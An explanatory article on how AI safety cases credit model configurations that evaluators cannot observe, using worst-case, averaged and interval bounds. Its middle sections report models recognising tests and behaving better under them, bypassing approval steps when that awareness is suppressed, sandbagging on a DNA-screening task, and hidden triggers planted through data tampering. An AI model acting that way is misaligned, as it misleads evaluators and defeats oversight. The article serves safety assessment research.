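# How AI safety cases treat model configurations that evaluators cannot observe: best-case, worst-case and averaged credit

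## Safety cases and the configuration of a model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since 2024 researchers and developers have been adapting them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Much of the evidence in these newer cases comes from tests that each run the model in a particular configuration, but customers often run the same model in other configurations.

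A developer might test a new model before selling it, using a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before anything a user types) that tells it to be a careful, helpful assistant. When testers ask for help with breaking into computer networks, the model either declines or gets the work wrong, and the developer records a pass. Once the model is on sale, one customer writes a new system prompt saying that the model works for a security firm and should answer every technical question. Another fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on thousands of its own support tickets. A third connects it to a web browser and lets it run code. None of these customers is using exactly the model that passed. The result may well carry over to all three, but the test report alone can't show that it does, and the developer may never see what the customers wrote.

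### Claim, argument and evidence

Papers on AI safety mostly take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the definition in full. The definition ends by limiting the claim to "a given application in a given environment", so a safety case covers a model only in a particular use and setting.

Many AI safety cases follow a scheme called Claims Arguments Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that connects them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to cyberattacks. Its top claim is that the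 system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level down covers a particular route to harm, in which the system raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testing this on real infrastructure would be unsafe, so evaluators use proxy tasks, in this case exercises in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The lowest-level claim, which a score can confirm, is that the model did no better on these tasks than an apprentice would.

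Two kinds of step connect the top of a safety case to the bottom. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of tasks". Goemans and colleagues attach to this substitution the side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent real-world use. The developer in the example above needs that side-claim, which its customers have made doubtful.

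Authors set different limits on acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. Goemans and colleagues prefer a limit stated in words, because they think nobody can yet measure AI risk reliably enough to compare it with a numerical limit.

### From nuclear plants to language models

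Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to 1965, and the safety consultancy Risktec's article *Regulatory reform* traces the concept to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Developers in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following fixed rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

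Work on safety cases turned to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework and a catalogue of arguments. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research agenda, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. The practice is still young. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the accompanying guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, and not deployment. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier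 AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Some safety engineers object to how AI developers have borrowed the safety case. Feakins and colleagues write that AI safety cases mostly justify a release after the system has been built, whereas a traditional case develops with the system from the start of development to decommissioning. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout the process, not because its test flights succeeded. This matters for untested configurations because an engineer who knows why a design works can often predict how it will behave in conditions nobody tried. Developers of language models have much less of that knowledge, since they discover what a model can do after training it, so they rely more on test results to infer how it will behave in untested conditions.

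### The inability argument and the argument from safeguards

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the main types of argument with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, the diamond is safe wherever it lies. It is also safe if the robber is able to steal it but is in jail, or is free and able to steal it but firmly committed to obeying the law.

The infant stands for the inability argument: the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, "even absent any safeguards", as Goemans and colleagues put it. Clymer and colleagues give the standard steps. A red team, which is a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if the model had no restrictions at all. The team designs proxy tasks that anyone following those routes would have to be able to do. It then fine-tunes the model on the tasks and finds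 that the model still fails. Three more premises have to hold before the conclusion follows:

- fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has;
- the model will stay incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment;
- the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for.

All three premises are, in effect, claims about set-ups that the red team did not run.

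The jail stands for the argument from safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The model may well be capable of harm, and the case rests on measures that prevent it. The developer first has to show that nobody can steal the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), since a thief could run the model without those measures. The developer then has to show that neither users nor the model can get around them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a case of this kind for the claim that a model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a threshold. In what follows, training a model to refuse harmful requests also counts as a safeguard, although it fits the analogy poorly because it changes what the robber is inclined to do. For that reason, Clymer and colleagues put resistance to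 jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's refusals) under trustworthiness.

Company policies use the two arguments in sequence. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) describes early-warning tests for each dangerous capability. As long as the tests do not trigger, the developer is essentially making an inability argument; once they trigger, it must have safeguards in place. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly requires that, once a model reaches "High" capability, safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk before release. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability. By late 2026, OpenAI was describing layers of safeguards: sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off computing environment), monitoring, alignment and system-level controls.

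Different changes can undermine an inability argument and an argument from safeguards. If a classifier fails or a customer has it switched off, the argument from safeguards may no longer hold, but a sound inability argument is unaffected. A new tool that makes the model better at hacking can directly undermine the inability argument. It can undermine the argument from safeguards only if the safeguards can't handle the model's new capabilities.

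### What makes up a configuration

A configuration is everything that fixes how a model behaves in a given use. It has six main parts.

A new version of a model's weights can replace the old one without the user's knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and updates, so the application's owner can't freeze the version it assessed. A model may handle a request safely one month and differently the next, under the same product name.

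The system prompt sets the model's role. A prompt stating that all users are licensed security testers may lead a model to answer a question it would decline from an anonymous user. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Training on worked demonstrations can enable a model to do a task it had consistently failed, which is why the inability argument requires such training.

Safeguards outside the model include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. An output classifier may block a dangerous answer that would otherwise reach the user.

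Tools and scaffolds extend what the model can do. A scaffold is software that lets a model work in many steps by feeding it the result of each action before it chooses the next. Goemans and colleagues list web browsers and scaffolds among the additions that can dramatically improve performance. They want separate tests for when a skilled attacker builds an agent around the model instead of chatting with it.

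Sampling settings, which are easy to overlook, control how randomly the model chooses each word and, if the term is read broadly, how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the user's chance of getting a solution within 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Buhl and colleagues include the model's configuration in the scope of a safety case, the statement of where the argument holds. Their sketch records the training, the fine-tuning, the form of access and the monitoring. It also includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and another for additional training, set at 10% of the original training compute. Once the actual gains or additional training exceed these buffers, the developer has to write a new case.

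### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators who want to know the most that a model can do need elicitation, which is prompting, tool-building or fine-tuning meant to bring out that maximum. In the most demanding form that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators revise prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning over several rounds on a set of practice tasks, and stop only when they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Anthropic's sketches add that someone should read the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was trying and had not refused.

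Refusals make it harder to measure ability, because a model that declines to write an attack program gets the same zero as a model that cannot write one. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, which has been trained to comply with requests but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Its score is good evidence of ability but little evidence of how often the product on sale would help an attacker, because customers normally get a different version.

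The distinction underneath is between capability and tendency (Anthropic's word for the latter is "proclivities"). Write $s(c)$ for the rate at which a model carries out some dangerous task in configuration $c$, and $C$ for the set of configurations under consideration. The model's capability is the highest rate anywhere in the set,

$$\max_{c \in C} s(c),$$

while its tendency in one configuration is just $s(c)$ for that $c$. A model might score 0 with its refusals in place and 0.6 as a helpful-only version, and both figures would be correct.

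Sampling error aside, tests can underestimate a model's capability but can't overestimate it. If evaluators try configurations $c_1, \dots, c_n$ from the set, the best rate they find is at most the true maximum. Clymer and colleagues likewise argue that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability, by having it perform the tasks, but will find it much harder to show that the ability is missing. Tests of tendency have a different problem, because a low rate in one configuration doesn't rule out a high rate in a neighboring one.

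### The inference at issue

A safety case that rests on testing therefore has to use results in $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to draw a conclusion about every configuration in which the model will run. This inference depends on some version of the side-claim about representative conditions, which authors often give little support for. Goemans and colleagues, who are unusually open about this, explicitly assume, without evidence, that they have identified all the key sources of under-elicitation.

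The developer in the opening example can narrow the conclusion, for instance by forbidding fine-tuning and making the case only for the product without it. It can test more configurations, though customers will keep writing new prompts after testing stops. It can also assume that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of a deployment assumption. The developer would have to justify this assumption, but if it holds, the developer can rule out a large class of dangerous configurations without testing them.

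Some configurations will remain hidden, meaning that evaluators have not observed them or cannot. A safety case has to assume some level of risk for these configurations, even if its writer never mentions them. That level is the credit the case gives them, and the writer can base it on the safest configuration, the most dangerous one in a stated set, or an average over the possibilities.

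## How a configuration can be hidden from evaluators

A configuration can be hidden from one evaluator but visible to another. A developer's own testers usually know which safeguards are running because their colleagues installed them, while an outside tester with an ordinary customer account sees only the model's answers. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, both testers may miss it. The table groups hidden configurations by what hides them.

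| What evaluators miss | Who sets it | Who can see it | Can it change after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known setting that nobody tested | The developer or a customer | Anyone with access to the setting, once they run the test | Yes, whenever whoever controls the setting changes it |
| A setting that the provider applies without notice | The provider | The provider's staff, and outsiders only if the provider tells them | Yes, within days and under the same product name |
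| A difference between the tested version and the released one | The developer, in choosing what to test and what to release | The developer's staff, and outsiders only through its documents | Release fixes the difference, but a later update can widen it |
| A change made after approval | The provider (updates) or a customer (fine-tuning) | Whoever makes the change, and the provider if the customer trains on its service | Yes, by definition |
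| A state inside the model | Training creates it, sometimes because someone tampered with the data, and an input switches it on | Possibly nobody, though developers can partly measure some states | Yes, since retraining can add or remove it and new inputs can set it off |

Anthropic's June 2026 release includes examples of all of these except deliberate tampering. The company sold the same weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra classifiers that send requests about high-risk topics, such as cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

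### Known settings that nobody tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the pair, gives some results for Mythos 5 only and others for Fable 5 only. In ProgramBench, for example, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block that type of task. Fable 5's performance there would not necessarily match that of Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks on which Anthropic tested both products, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and the product's score landed between those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

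Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with a light form of its automated audit, in which a second model invents situations and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The second model could not offer interactive sandboxes and could take at most 50 actions. How the helpful-only version behaves in a longer session with live tools is therefore unknown, although Anthropic could find out by running the fuller audit.

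### A tested version that differs from the released one

Developers test models during training, so some results come from snapshots, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. For Mythos 5, the expert red teams, the automated tests on known biological weapons and the uplift trials all used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it never directly compared this snapshot with the final model, but says it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

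That expectation is plausible, and the company did run its automated novel-weapons tests on the final weights. But customers can't buy the helpful-only snapshot, so outsiders can't check the similarity that part of the assessment depends on.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the model's system card caused an open dispute over the same problem. The paper version of the card lists two checkpoints. OpenAI tested the released version for disallowed content, but used a near-final one for external red teaming and for tests of dangerous capabilities. It argued that the earlier results still applied because only incremental training separated the two, mainly to improve how the model followed instructions and formats. In a post called *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had failed, in ways that mattered, to test the model it released.

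His title goes too far, because some of the tests did use the released version. But he had a point about dangerous capabilities. A model that follows instructions better might well do better on a long task with many steps, so the late changes could have affected those scores. Rerunning a sample of the tests on the released version would have given OpenAI direct evidence for its claim.

### Changes made after approval

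An evaluator who approved a model does not learn that a customer has since fine-tuned it unless someone reports the change. The provider has a record of the training data if the customer used the provider's fine-tuning service, but nobody else has a record if the customer downloaded the weights and trained them at home.

Providers also make changes, sometimes without changing the weights. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly altered its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it perform worse.

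An update can also make a model safer in only one product. Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A company that builds on the same weights with its own prompt may not get the benefit. Results from claude.ai would then overstate the safety of that company's product. There are also theorems that limit what any test before an update can establish about the model after it.

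### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, its system card disclosed a safeguard that users would not be able to see. The safeguard targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models, for example with building the infrastructure for distributed training or designing chips for machine learning. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. Flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology would go visibly to another model. On frontier AI development, Fable 5 itself would go on answering, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods as examples:

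- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal computations in a chosen direction while it runs;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its stated reason was concern about speeding up other developers whose systems might carry similar risks without similar protections.

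Anthropic had announced the safeguard but would not tell users when it was acting on them. Goldman reports that a backlash began within hours, including among AI safety researchers who usually side with the company. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had in its other high-risk areas.

Anthropic backed down the next day and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). It also apologised and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which let the company ship quickly with few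 false alarms.

By 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the system card. In its apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model and the user is told which model answered. The API, which programs use to access the model, blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can choose to have a fallback model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

Suppose that an outside evaluator had tested Fable 5 on such requests before the reversal and found that it completed 30% of the tasks. Write $s$ for the success rate of the unmodified model, $s'$ for its rate under the safeguard and $q$ for the share of test requests that the safeguard caught. The evaluator observes

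$$s_{\text{obs}} = (1-q)\,s + q\,s'.$$

An observed success rate of 30% could come from a model that succeeds 30% of the time with no interference ($q = 0$). It could equally come from a model that normally succeeds 60% of the time, if a safeguard caught half the requests and made all of those fail ($q = 0.5$, $s' = 0$). The published 0.03% can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it covers all traffic, while this test consists entirely of requests that the safeguard targeted. Comparing the test requests with similar ones just outside the forbidden topic wouldn't distinguish the cases either, since a lower score on the test requests might only mean that those tasks were harder.

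The evaluator could have concluded that an account like theirs got that much help in that week. This is useful for a safety case about the product as sold, provided that the safeguard stays in place. It does not support an inability argument about the weights, which might do twice as well with the safeguard off. The figure would also have been out of date within days, because the product changed.

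An evaluator who randomly sampled 1,000 requests from ordinary traffic would probably have missed the safeguard. It affected 0.03% of requests, so the chance that the sample included at least one affected request would have been $1 - 0.9997^{1000}$, or about 26%.

Anthropic at least published what it was doing. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a provider could make such changes without disclosing them, apply them to a small group or one person, and withdraw them quickly. Without a technical way to verify which configuration is running, outsiders would have to take the provider's word for it.

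Such a setting can also leave a model less protected than outsiders assume. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone testing the public product in those months would have encountered the filters and had little reason to suspect that other traffic bypassed them.

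### Triggers and the recognition of tests

Even someone who knows every external setting can miss a state inside the model that only a trigger activates. A trigger is an input or circumstance that switches a model into behaviour it does not otherwise show. For instance, a model might write sound code unless a request contains a particular phrase, and testers who never type that phrase will see only sound code. An attacker could plant such a trigger by tampering with the training data, or training could produce one by accident.

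The trigger for a hidden configuration can be that the model is not being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It became a prominent concern in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and appeared to behave especially well in them, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised a similar doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment had been.

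Anthropic measured Mythos 5's evaluation awareness in three ways. It used probes, which look for known patterns in the model's internal computations, and natural language autoencoders, which turn those computations into short English descriptions. It also asked the model after each exchange how likely the exchange was to have been a test. All three methods found high rates of awareness across the company's automated audit. Awareness was lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff. The probes scored those scenarios about the same as real use, but the other two methods found markedly more awareness in them than in real use. The three measures agreed only weakly, so they may capture different things, or some may be mostly noise.

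A model may know it is being tested without behaving differently. To check whether the knowledge changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness and reran 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model tended to mention being tested. Suppressing the pattern associated with behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. It more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, and it bypassed approval steps, but self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare.

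These results are hard to interpret, because suppressing some irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, affected misbehaviour by similar or smaller amounts. Part of the increase may be an effect of any disturbance to the model. Still, the experiment is some evidence that the audit makes Mythos 5 look a little better behaved than it would be if it suspected nothing.

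### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, can undermine the inability argument. If a model sandbags on a test of a dangerous capability, the developer may conclude that the model lacks that capability and leave out safeguards it needs. A model can sandbag because a person instructed it to or because it chose to.

Anthropic looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, most of them from the helpful-only version working on biology. Another Claude model scored each transcript, and a researcher read the nine that passed a low threshold. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing and then decided to try properly. In two, it reasoned that it shouldn't try its hardest on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. The last was harmless, because the model had declined to game a benchmark.

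Although there are only two such transcripts, they matter because developers use helpful-only models to rule out this sort of reluctance. Anthropic judges the effect on its conclusions to be small, because it saw no materially worse work as a result and several of its most important biology tests involved tasks that the model had no reason to find objectionable. The check is also limited because the scoring model could read only what Claude wrote, including its written reasoning, so it would probably have missed a model that held back without showing it in the text.

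### Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Besides its system cards, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models together. The February 2026 report had a section on evaluation awareness and another on whether sandbagging could distort Anthropic's assessment of what the models can do. In August, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low".

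According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic believes models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Models may also know more than researchers think about how people monitor them. A misaligned model could underperform to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests but admits that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. It therefore wants some arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

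Much of the August report depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (who publishes as thezvi) thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence for it. Anthropic observed in tests that its models are bad at hiding their reasoning and actions, but a model with strong covert capabilities might have hidden those capabilities too. He grants that the readings of the model's internal computations offer some reassurance. He also rejects the report's view that evaluation awareness only partially undermines the alignment assessment, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most reason to behave well in a test.

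The disagreement depends on whether a model recognises every test scenario or only most of them. Suppose a misaligned model recognises 90% of scenarios, behaves well in all of those and misbehaves in half of the rest. It looks clean in 95% of scenarios, but the chance that it looks clean in 100 independent ones is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A large and varied set of tests can therefore still catch a model that recognises most of them. If the model recognises every scenario, though, it passes them all, however many there are. Anthropic's measurements on Mythos 5 don't show which case is closer to the truth, because the scenarios built from real sessions looked like real use on one measure and like tests on the other two.

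## Best-case, worst-case and averaged credit defined

Three short formulas express the ways of giving credit to hidden configurations. Write $R(c)$ for the risk in configuration $c$, such as the chance that a harmful request succeeds. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of reachable configurations, meaning those that some user, attacker, operator or developer could bring about in the deployment under assessment. Best-case credit is the lowest risk in the set, worst-case credit is the highest, and averaged credit is a weighted mean:

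$$R_{\text{best}} = \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R(c), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R(c), \qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} p(c)\,R(c).$$

The weights $p(c)$ add up to 1. Each is either the share of use that takes place in configuration $c$ or the probability that $c$ is the one running.

The average always lies between the other two figures. To give worst-case credit, the developer has to decide which configurations are reachable but needn't know how often each is used. Adding a configuration to the set can raise the maximum but never lower it. Averaged credit also requires weights for how often each configuration is used. A writer can give best-case credit without computing a minimum, by reporting the result for one well-protected configuration and applying it to the rest.

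### When a high score is the worst case

People who test models for usefulness and people who test them for danger use "best" in opposite senses. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on the same tasks in many wordings. It defines a model's maximum performance as its highest score across the wordings, and its average performance as its mean score across them. It recommends the maximum for a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average for a developer presenting a new model.

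In a safety case, "best" and "worst" refer to safety, so for a dangerous task the worst case is the configuration in which the model scores highest. On a rhyming task, for example, one small model scored 0.17 on average across prompts and 0.74 with its highest-scoring prompt. A company that wanted rhymes would use that prompt. If the task had been to find security holes in a hospital's network, the 0.74 would have been the worst case, because an attacker could use that prompt too.

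### Four configurations and a limit of 1%

In this invented example, a developer sells access to a model that runs in four configurations, and all four receive harmful requests.

| Configuration | Chance that a harmful request succeeds | Share of harmful requests | Successes per million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard setting | 0.1% | 90% | 900 |
| B: customer's own system prompt | 0.5% | 8% | 400 |
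| C: customer's fine-tuning | 4% | 1.9% | 760 |
| D: safeguards off | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |

Best-case credit is 0.1%, the figure for A. Worst-case credit is 20%, the figure for D. Averaged credit is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.08 \times 0.5\% + 0.019 \times 4\% + 0.001 \times 20\% = 0.226\%,$$

or about 0.23%. If the developer has set a limit of 1%, the model passes on best-case and averaged credit and fails on worst-case credit. An evaluator who had tested only A would know only the first row. To apply the worst-case rule, that evaluator would have to test D as well or assume a figure for it.

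The average depends heavily on configurations C and D, which receive 2% of the harmful requests but account for 960 of the 2,260 successes. Each percentage point of requests that moves from A to D adds about 0.2 points to the average, which reaches the 1% limit when D's share is about 4%. The developer could therefore underestimate D's share by a factor of nearly 40 and the model would still be within the limit. That margin is wide if the share is stable, but much less comfortable if somebody might publish a way to switch the safeguards off.

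The weights here are shares of harmful requests. A developer who used shares of all traffic instead would get the wrong average if people with harmful aims sought out C and D more often than other customers did.

Under the other meaning of $p(c)$, the average reflects the evaluator's uncertainty. Suppose an outside evaluator believes that every request runs in A, but sees a 1% chance that the provider has silently switched the safeguards off for everyone. The average is $0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 20\%$, or about 0.3%. This is close to the earlier figure of about 0.23%, but that figure was the share of harmful requests that succeed. Here the share is either 0.1% or 20%, and the evaluator does not know which. Both averages pass the limit, but the second passes despite a 1% chance that the true risk is twenty times the limit.

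### A mixed rule

Different people control different parts of a configuration, which is a reason to treat the parts differently. Write a configuration as $c = (d, a, v)$. Here $d$ stands for the settings that the developer controls, $a$ for whatever an attacker can choose, and $v$ for ordinary variation that nobody steers towards harm, such as the random choice of words. The mixed rule holds the developer's settings at their verified values $d^{*}$, takes the maximum over the attacker's choices and averages over the rest:

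$$R_{\text{mixed}} = \max_{a} \sum_{v} p(v)\,R(d^{*}, a, v).$$

"Verified" means somebody has checked that the setting applies to every account. A developer who intends to keep a classifier on but hasn't checked should still count the configuration without it as reachable.

Suppose the percentages in the example already average over ordinary variation. Anyone can open an account, write a system prompt and pay for fine-tuning, so an attacker can choose between A, B and C. Configuration D exists because the developer has a switch that turns the safeguards off for selected partners, and an attacker might gain access to a partner's account. If the developer removes the switch and confirms that no account still has it, the maximum falls from 20% to 4%, and the model still fails. If the developer also withdraws fine-tuning, the maximum falls to 0.5% and the model passes.

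If the displaced requests go to A, withdrawing fine-tuning alone lowers the average from 0.23% to 0.15%, while barring D lowers it only to 0.21%. A developer using averaged credit would therefore start by withdrawing fine-tuning. But that alone leaves the maximum at 20%, so a developer working from the maximum has to start by barring D.

The formula assumes that the attacker has to choose before knowing how the ordinary variation will turn out. Suppose that a provider switches at random between two versions of a model, and that an attacker has two jailbreaks. Each jailbreak works 10% of the time on one version and never on the other. An attacker who can't tell the versions apart succeeds 5% of the time with either jailbreak. One who can tell them apart succeeds 10% of the time. For that attacker the maximum belongs inside the sum,

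$$\sum_{v} p(v) \max_{a} R(d^{*}, a, v),$$

which is never smaller than the first version and may be larger.

### An interval for unseen use

The example supplied a risk and a share for every configuration, and a real evaluator often has neither. Suppose that the evaluator observes a risk of $r$ in the use it can see, and knows only that a share $u$ of harmful requests arrives in configurations it can't see. If the risk in the unseen part is $x$, the overall risk is $(1-u)r + ux$. Since $x$ is a probability, it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so

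$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; R_{\text{overall}} \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u.$$

With $r = 0.1\%$ and $u = 2\%$, the overall risk lies between about 0.1%, if the unseen use is perfectly safe, and about 2.1%, if every harmful request in it succeeds. The observed risk is a tenth of the 1% limit, but the evaluator can't say whether the product meets the limit. The upper end would be within the limit only if the unseen share were at most $(1\% - 0.1\%)/(1 - 0.1\%)$, or about 0.9%.

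The practice of reporting such intervals owes most to the economist Charles Manski. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reviews the field he did much to build, which economists call partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if the data and the assumptions narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single value. Manski's basic case is a survey in which some people don't answer. For this case he derives the interval above in the same way, and its width equals the share of missing answers.

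Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the interval. A larger survey sample reduces sampling error, but it also includes more people who don't answer. Similarly, if the evaluator ran another million tests in the visible configurations, the interval would still be 2 percentage points wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that only a better type of data narrows the interval, such as data with fewer missing answers. For a safety case, that means getting access to the hidden configurations.

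The same work uses "worst case bounds" for both ends of such an interval, because they allow for every possibility consistent with the data. Worst-case credit corresponds only to the upper end.

In 1954, long before the idea caught on, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of missing answers in a review of the Kinsey Report, the survey of sexual behaviour. According to Manski, Cochran later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise reports that he gave up on worst-case bounds because they were often very conservative. This is a fair complaint about the interval above, because if 30% of harmful requests were unseen, the upper end would be at least 30% whatever the tests had found.

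To get a narrower interval from the same data, an evaluator has to make an assumption. The most convenient one is that the unseen part resembles the seen part, so $x = r$ and the interval shrinks to 0.1%. Survey researchers call this "missing at random". Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. There is a particular reason to doubt it for hidden configurations, since someone who has switched the safeguards off may have done so to get harmful answers.

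The evaluator can also make weaker assumptions. If the evaluator has grounds to think that no hidden configuration is riskier than D, then $x$ is at most 20%, the upper end drops to about 0.5% and the product passes. That result depends entirely on those grounds. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

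Evaluators can also combine intervals. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the invented product has a second sales region, where the observed risk is 0.3% and only 0.5% of harmful requests are unseen. The true risk there is between about 0.3% and 0.8%. If the true risk is the same in both regions, it lies within that range in the first region too, and meets the limit. But if customers fine-tune more in one region than in the other, the evaluator cannot justify combining the two intervals.

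*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* applies this kind of reasoning to models that help people make decisions. The 2026 paper derives upper and lower bounds on the outcome of deploying an untrialled model. For each case, the method matches the new model, where possible, with trialled models that made the same prediction. Because this requires the new model's predictions, the method suits a known configuration that somebody can run, but not a hidden one whose outputs the evaluator can't see.

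### Deciding when the interval crosses the limit

A developer with an interval from 0.1% to 2.1% still has to decide whether to release the product. Manski describes three criteria for such choices. One is to maximise expected welfare, which corresponds to averaged credit and is open to a decision-maker who finds it credible to put probabilities on the possibilities. Another, for a decision-maker who doesn't, is maximin, which selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad and corresponds to worst-case credit.

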